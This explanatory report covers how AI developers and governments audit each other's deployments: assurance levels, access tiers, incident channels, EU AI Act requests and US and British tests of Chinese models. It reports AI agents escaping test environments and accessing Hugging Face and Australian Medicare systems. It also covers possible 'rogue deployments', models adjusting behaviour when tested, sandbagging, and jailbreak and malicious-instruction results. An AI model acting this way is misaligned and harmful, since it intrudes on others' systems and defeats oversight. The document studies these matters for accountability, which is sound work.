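# How One AI Developer or Government Can Audit Another's Deployments

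## What it means to review an AI deployment one does not control

An AI deployment is any running use of an AI model, such as a public chatbot, a coding agent that only a company's own engineers use, or an analysis tool on a defence ministry's servers. Other parties often depend on how a deployment runs but have no say over it, so they cannot simply order a review. For example, a company that sells a model to a government may want to know what the government does with it, and a government may want to know whether a model built abroad is safe for the people who use it at home.

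Reviewing an AI deployment one does not control is difficult because the developer or government that runs it (the reviewed party) has the logs, the model and the staff who know how the system works from day to day, and can refuse access to any of them. The developer or government that wants the examination (the reviewing party) must negotiate for access or rely on public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers that allow outside reviews mostly use individually negotiated contracts with confidential terms, and keep considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

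Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, carried out by someone qualified, to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. Testing a model is only one part of an audit. The paper's definitions are useful, although it partly argues for its co-authors' own work, since several of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

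Verification is narrower and concerns one specific claim or commitment. The word is used most often in relations between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use it for processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Brundage and colleagues define deployment as making a system available for direct, economically relevant use, whether by outsiders or by an organisation's own staff. They limit their proposals to companies that develop frontier models (those no more than a year behind the best) and exclude organisations that only run models built by others, such as a ministry that has bought its model.

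### The model, the deployment and the decision to deploy

A reviewer can examine the model itself. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, did this with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The reviewer can instead examine the deployment, meaning who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) looked at how four developers used and monitored AI agents inside their own companies.

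An auditor can separately review the decision to deploy, including who approved the system, on what evidence, and whether anyone objected. In aviation, for example, the American regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests found that 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Testing the aircraft would not have revealed these problems. An auditor of an AI developer would look for signs of similar pressure and fear in release checklists, escalation logs and conversations with staff.

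A clean test of a model is weaker evidence about the deployment than one might hope. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of an organisation as if it stood for the whole. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, and the tested one may be the best behaved. Even the same version acts differently once someone changes its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window helps to fulfil it inside software that chains many steps together. A company may also guard its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposed to a thief, who could run them without safeguards. The error can also overstate the risk, since a model with worrying abilities may do little harm behind strong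 controls.

A reviewer can learn almost nothing about the decision to deploy from a clean test result, because it does not show that anyone would have acted on a bad one.

Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and evaluators worry that the models adjust their behaviour to pass. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the test's specific settings.

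One kind of model test carries over fairly well to deployments. If a version of the model with its safeguards removed cannot perform a dangerous task, even when skilled testers try to make it do so, then the safeguards matter less for that task. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing such versions to find the worst case. But the result holds only for the version and tools tested, and only if the model performed as well as it could.

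### Internal deployment

Internal deployments are the hardest for outsiders to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. With an internal system, they learn only what the company chooses to tell them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

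Each internal use of an AI system can also be more dangerous than an external one. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system read private code, modify experimental code or launch training runs. Engineers can retrain and reconnect such a system continuously, so there may be no release date around which to schedule a test.

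In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper instead recommends embedded evaluators, who are independent reviewers working inside a developer. Apollo was preparing to offer this service, so it has a stake in the argument, but its point about timing seems right.

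Legislation only partly covers internal use. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly cover it and require quarterly summaries, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent check on what a company reports. A proposed federal bill would let regulators request code and model weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to ask.

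### What each party can offer or withhold

A developer that wants to examine a rival's systems has little to offer except the same access to its own, which it can withdraw if the rival backs out. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models on roughly these terms. The developer can also publish what it learns as an ordinary user of the rival's product. Neither option gains it much access to the rival's internal workings, because companies are especially reluctant to show trade secrets to a competitor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that in autumn 2026 the laboratories were worried that even the staff of outside evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals.

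An AI supplier with a government customer can write conditions into the contract, and can decline to renew or update the model if the government will not show how it uses the model. The supplier has less leverage when the model runs in a data centre that the customer controls. Developers sometimes transfer custom weights to such data centres, after which the supplier can stop sending improvements but may be unable to switch off what it has already delivered. A government that wants to review its supplier also has leverage, because it is paying. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence, though they concede that some frontier developers do not sell to governments.

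A government controls a foreign developer's access to its market. The European Union uses this power on ordinary goods by requiring an accredited outside body to review the design of a high-risk product before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The EU is less strict with AI, and its AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them, according to NPR. A model that a company uses only in its own offices abroad never enters the market, so the threat of exclusion affects it only indirectly, through the other products the company wants to sell.

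Rival governments can offer each other reciprocity and can threaten to leave an agreement or publicise a suspected breach. Brundage and colleagues assume that rivals will not open their AI projects to each other even on these terms, and suggest independent auditors as trusted intermediaries. They describe the assumption as conservative, because rival states have allowed mutual inspection of missile facilities. The feasibility of verification also depends on what the agreement covers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. But they see severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile devices in areas such as weapons.

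### Levels of access

The least intrusive evidence is the public record of safety policies, regulatory filings and system cards, which are the reports developers publish with new models. The reviewed party wrote most of these documents, and system cards often leave out the method behind a test result.

With black-box access, a reviewer can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, training or logs. Most outside evaluators have had only this kind of access. Their tests show what one version of the model did during the test, but do not establish that the same version is in use. Scher and Thiergart list this problem among the main difficulties countries would face in evaluating each other's models.

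Partial ("gray-box") access to a model's internals might include its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) and the raw scores behind its choice of words. Complete ("white-box") access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data. With enough access, a reviewer can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities or look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, but may still not know who uses the model.

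Logs record what the system did, and the monitoring software's code shows which uses it does and doesn't monitor. Records of computing power can expose an undeclared training run or deployment.

Interviews with staff can show whether they follow the written procedure and what happens to someone who objects. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, and neither needs new technology.

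These levels of access are roughly in order of intrusiveness, but a reviewing party need not gain them in sequence. A supplier whose model runs in a ministry's data centre has known the weights from the start but may never see a log. A reviewer can also be given several kinds of access together. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, as each evaluation required, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

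### How much confidence an audit buys

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, not how well the company performed. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out | Rough cost |
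|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, sample logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
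| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs, signed evidence from chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

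Brundage and colleagues consider their cost estimates very uncertain. The most important division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because at AAL-2 and below the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying. A customer choosing a supplier may be able to accept that assumption, but a government checking a rival cannot. This is why they call the top level, AAL-4, "treaty-grade" and mention cooperation between the United States and China as a possible use. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

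### Five questions for any review

An assurance level still leaves out much of the agreement between the two parties. Five questions bring out what is missing: who chooses what the reviewer examines, what the reviewer can see, whether the reviewer is competent and independent, who controls publication, and what follows from a bad finding. METR's review of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is a good case to apply them to, because METR has been unusually frank about the terms.

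The companies partly chose the material METR reviewed. METR asked for each developer's most capable internal model, and the developers supplied it along with information about how they used and monitored AI. Each developer could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR had considerable access by the standards of the field, including to the models' raw chains of thought.

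Even a competent reviewer needs enough time. SecureBio got four business days with Astra, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says that twenty or more are often necessary. Few would doubt METR's competence, but its independence is harder to establish. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, and that this free use and its work with non-public models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. This incentive visibly affected the review, in which METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

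METR had more control over publication than in some earlier engagements, where companies could review and approve its reports. This time companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. METR's published terms neither penalize a company for such a finding nor require it to fix the problem, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. When a client withholds evidence without good reason, financial auditors can at least count the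 refusal against the client in their published opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. A company that can leave without notice avoids even that, because the public never learns that it refused.

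## Information requests, incident channels and inquiries

A developer or government that wants to know how another party's AI system behaved can start by asking. A full inquiry has five parts: a trigger, such as an accident or a press report; a question; a duty or incentive to answer; an answer; and a way to check the answer against other evidence. Many inquiries lack at least one of these. For example, Anthropic reportedly asked the defence contractor Palantir how the American military had used Anthropic's model, but it asked as a supplier, without a regulator's power to demand a reply. Other inquiries never begin because the party that would ask doesn't know that anything happened.

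### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024, meeting for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. They reached no concrete agreement and scheduled no second meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024).

The US and Chinese governments went further in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both in almost the same words, but uses Donald Trump's preferred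 term, "super intelligence", instead of AI.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence and foreign policy, describes both the dialogue and the channel as lacking any mechanism for verification or enforcement. Each government can therefore use the channel to send a warning or ask a question, but the other has no duty to answer, and the channel provides no way to check what either side says.

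Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the summit, gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November. He described a direct line for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would show each government how the other tests models, but not necessarily what the tests found.

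Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main addition concerned military use of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says more generally that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The more specific military commitment therefore rests on Bessent's description. It would also be hard for an outsider to check, because the evidence that a person approved a particular operation would mostly be in the armed forces' own records.

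The Shenzhen meeting seems to have left the working details of the channel open. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had to settle them. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but the White House had not answered a request for further comment when Frudd (2026) reported the remark in *Bessent* two days later. That week Trump also told the leaders at the summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, but afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

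### Is a channel without verification worth having?

The War on the Rocks article argues for treating the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and see more of each other's activities, so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline led to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals in 1987, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' role to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

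A measure like this can also produce some evidence, because once two governments have said what they will tell each other, a failure to do so is a warning sign. But a government can easily stop complying. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, at a time when a misunderstanding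 at sea would have been especially dangerous.

A more basic objection is that neither government yet receives the information it would have to pass on. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the largest developers, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify a regulator. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

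China's government has far more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that several agencies share the oversight of AI and some lack technical staff. They add that many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

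A government that is able to share information about an incident may still be unwilling to. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks a major incident could change how Beijing manages the release of its models. But the summary of her discussion in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that Beijing would withhold information about what had happened, based on its handling of COVID-19.

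The channel still has some use despite these objections, because a government that learns of an incident from its own agencies or the press can use it to ask or warn the other side. But the objections make silence very hard to interpret. If Washington hears nothing from Beijing, there may have been no incident, Beijing may not know of one, or it may have decided not to tell.

### Consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention

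A formal duty to consult does not solve this problem by itself, as two disputes over biological weapons show. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. Article V obliges members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the treaty but, unlike some arms treaties, the convention gives no inspectors the right to visit a suspected site. A member can ask for a formal meeting, open to all the others, to discuss a complaint. Members have held two of these meetings.

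Cuba requested the first in 1997. It accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from a State Department aircraft flying over the island on 21 October 1996. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen the aircraft release some kind of mist, and Cuban authorities found the insect on crops that December. When Cuba asked for an explanation through diplomatic channels, the United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to show the airliner where he was. Cuba rejected this answer and took the matter to a meeting in Geneva in August 1997. Ian Soutar, the British diplomat who chaired it, reported in December that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible.

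Russia requested the second meeting in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were involved in work on biological weapons, and asked the Ukrainian and American governments about the laboratories' projects and pathogens. Both answered that the laboratories worked on public health and the safe handling of disease samples, and gave presentations on the programme. The members met in August and September but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission of investigation. In the November vote, only Russia and China supported the proposal, three members opposed it and ten abstained.

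Both complaints had a trigger, a question, a treaty duty to consult and an answer, but nobody had the authority to gather evidence on the spot and then decide between the two accounts. Ten months had passed between the flight and the meeting on Cuba's complaint, and the insect had already spread elsewhere in the Caribbean, so it could have arrived by another route. In Russia's case, a description of a laboratory's work could not refute the charge, because the same equipment and pathogen samples can be used for either public health or weapons research. Russia was also at war with one of the countries it accused, and its questions served as propaganda whatever the answers were.

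### Information requests under the EU AI Act

The European Union can press a foreign company for information much harder than these governments could press each other. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model (one with many different uses) on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

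Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

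Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate risks of large-scale harm, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Evaluators may therefore compare the company's written answer with the model.

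Fines for a general-purpose model can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the company gives a misleading answer or refuses access for an evaluation. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall.

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set covered safety and security, including how companies used outside evaluators and monitored models already on the market. Another covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright set went to more than thirty companies, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for both sets together. It is therefore unclear how many companies received the safety questions. The Commission initially did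 not name the recipients. Reports in October, including cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

The Commission had sent questions to companies including Chinese ones, and by 11 October it was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers have a transition period for models they released before the Act's obligations began in August 2025, so an incomplete answer about an older model may not be a breach.

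The replies did not give the Commission all the information it wanted, so on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press.

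Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents have been doing. This seriously limits Article 91, because the threat of a fine can make a company tell the truth about what it knows, but doesn't help if the company kept no records or never searched for incidents. A regulator may need to ask how the company looked for incidents as well as what it found.

Evaluations under Article 92 also cannot show what an agent did in the past. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not depend on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. These would help it check claims about what a model can do. To find out in November what an agent did in July, however, it would need logs from July, which it would have to request from the company or from the organisation whose systems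 the agent entered.

### The Australian inquiry into OpenAI

Australia had no such powers when an OpenAI agent got into a government system there. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation of an unreleased model, the agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing its training and test runs for other incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

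The email came twelve weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September, and on 6 October a parliamentary committee that was already studying AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

OpenAI's reasons for answering were mostly political and commercial. Australia had no mandatory system for reporting AI-related security incidents, although the government was considering one. Knowingly misleading a parliamentary committee can amount to contempt, but Parliament would struggle to punish an executive who lives abroad. However, OpenAI wanted to keep working in Australia, where the government was trying to attract American AI investment and the story had dominated the news.

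Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed giving notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have given notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

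Kwon also told the committee that the email was misdirected because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it is a single case, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

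Much of the underlying evidence stayed with OpenAI. The company described the June breach as accidental and unsophisticated, and said the agent had reached no personal health records. Press accounts of the hearing do not include the agent's logs or the exact day in August when staff found the breach, and they do not name most of the organisations OpenAI had notified. OpenAI was still using its own AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and its review of earlier tests reached back to November 2025. Kwon's statement that the company knew of no further Australian cases was therefore provisional. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had let outside reviewers examine evidence of what its agents did, but accounts of the Sydney hearing mention no similar arrangement for Australia.

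Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified to the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. This may well be true, but the committee had no obvious way to test it, since it depends on what Anthropic searched for and how well the search worked. OpenAI's admission was easier to check because it concerned a specific portal on a specific day. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could look for traces of the visit in its own systems, and the government set up a task force to investigate.

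### What made an answer informative

The five cases differ most in the duty to answer and in the means of checking.

| Inquiry | Trigger | Question | Duty or incentive to answer | Answer | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, 2026 | A serious AI incident, not yet defined | Possible through the channel | Mutual interest only | No reported use | None agreed |
| Cuba's complaint, 1997 | Aircraft sighting, then a crop pest | What did the aircraft release? | Treaty duty to consult | Smoke, as a signal | Other members' views; no inspectors |
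| Russia's complaint, 2022 | Claims about laboratories in Ukraine | What work do they do? | Treaty duty to consult | Public health and safety | None that both sides accepted |
| EU requests, 2026 | New legal powers and agent incidents | How do you test and monitor models? What incidents occurred? | Legal duty, deadline and fines | First replies under review; further questions sent | Press and incident reports; evaluation possible |
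| Australian inquiry, 2026 | OpenAI's own email | What happened, and why the delay? | Political and commercial pressure | Apology, dates and some causes | The agency's own systems; government task force |

Deadlines seem to have brought faster answers. OpenAI had no fixed time limit, and it did not tell Australia about the breach for weeks after finding it because it was waiting to learn more. The Commission set a deadline and had replies to review about six weeks after its first requests. Prompt answers are also easier to check, since physical traces fade and organisations delete old logs. Cuba's complaint shows how much harder it is to establish what happened after months have passed.

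A reviewing party has more reason to believe a company's reply if the company can be penalized for false answers. According to Mondaq, under the AI Act a company need not answer a simple request for certain AI systems, as distinct from the underlying models, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. It is still uncertain whether the fines will work as intended. In November, Virkkunen described requests as the first stage of enforcement, with formal investigations as a possible later step.

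Independent evidence probably matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether a penalty is due. It can come from outside the reviewed company. A victim can use its server logs to check a developer's account of an intrusion, if it knows which system and day to examine. In the Medicare case, Australia learned where to look only because OpenAI told it.

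## Testing another party's models, with and without its help

A reviewing party can also produce independent evidence by testing the other party's model, often without needing permission. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have released leading models this way, so the American and British governments can test them without asking.

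### American evaluations of Chinese models

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

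The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much larger. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

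Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". Readers have reason to be wary of a test whose sponsor wants a particular result, especially since some of the benchmarks are private, so DeepSeek cannot rerun them. But CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. Although it found in 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, it found the following spring that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

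By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. When CAISI (2026) tested it that April, it found that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can pick the benchmarks on which its model does best, and a model may have been trained on the answers to public ones. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

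CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. From the successes and failures, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The lag in months is the time since American models first reached the Chinese model's score.

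CAISI applied the same method to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's choice to use a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests also affected the results, since scores were 5–10% lower without it.

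In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software step by step. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone running a downloaded copy would have them. This is a fair comparison for a company deciding which model to run on its own servers, but Z.ai's own service may have filters that CAISI did not test.

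### The British comparison

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a narrower study that covered only cyber ability. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks that they had to break into over many steps. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

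According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. Jack Clark also wrote in *Import AI 465* (2026) that the gap had shrunk in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models the study used for comparison.

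The results from the two institutes are easiest to compare side by side.

| Chinese model | Tester | What it measured | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including mathematics and cyber | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
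| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several fields, including mathematics and cyber | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, despite using different tasks. Most of the variation in the table comes from differences in what they measured. V4 Pro did well on short cyber tasks but badly on the long network attack, where it fell behind a model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates V4 Pro's lag. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has few simulated networks. The score also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a specific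 cyber skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its comparison also predicts little about later models. Two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026, and the study could not show how soon open models would match them. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months.

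### Knowing which model is being tested

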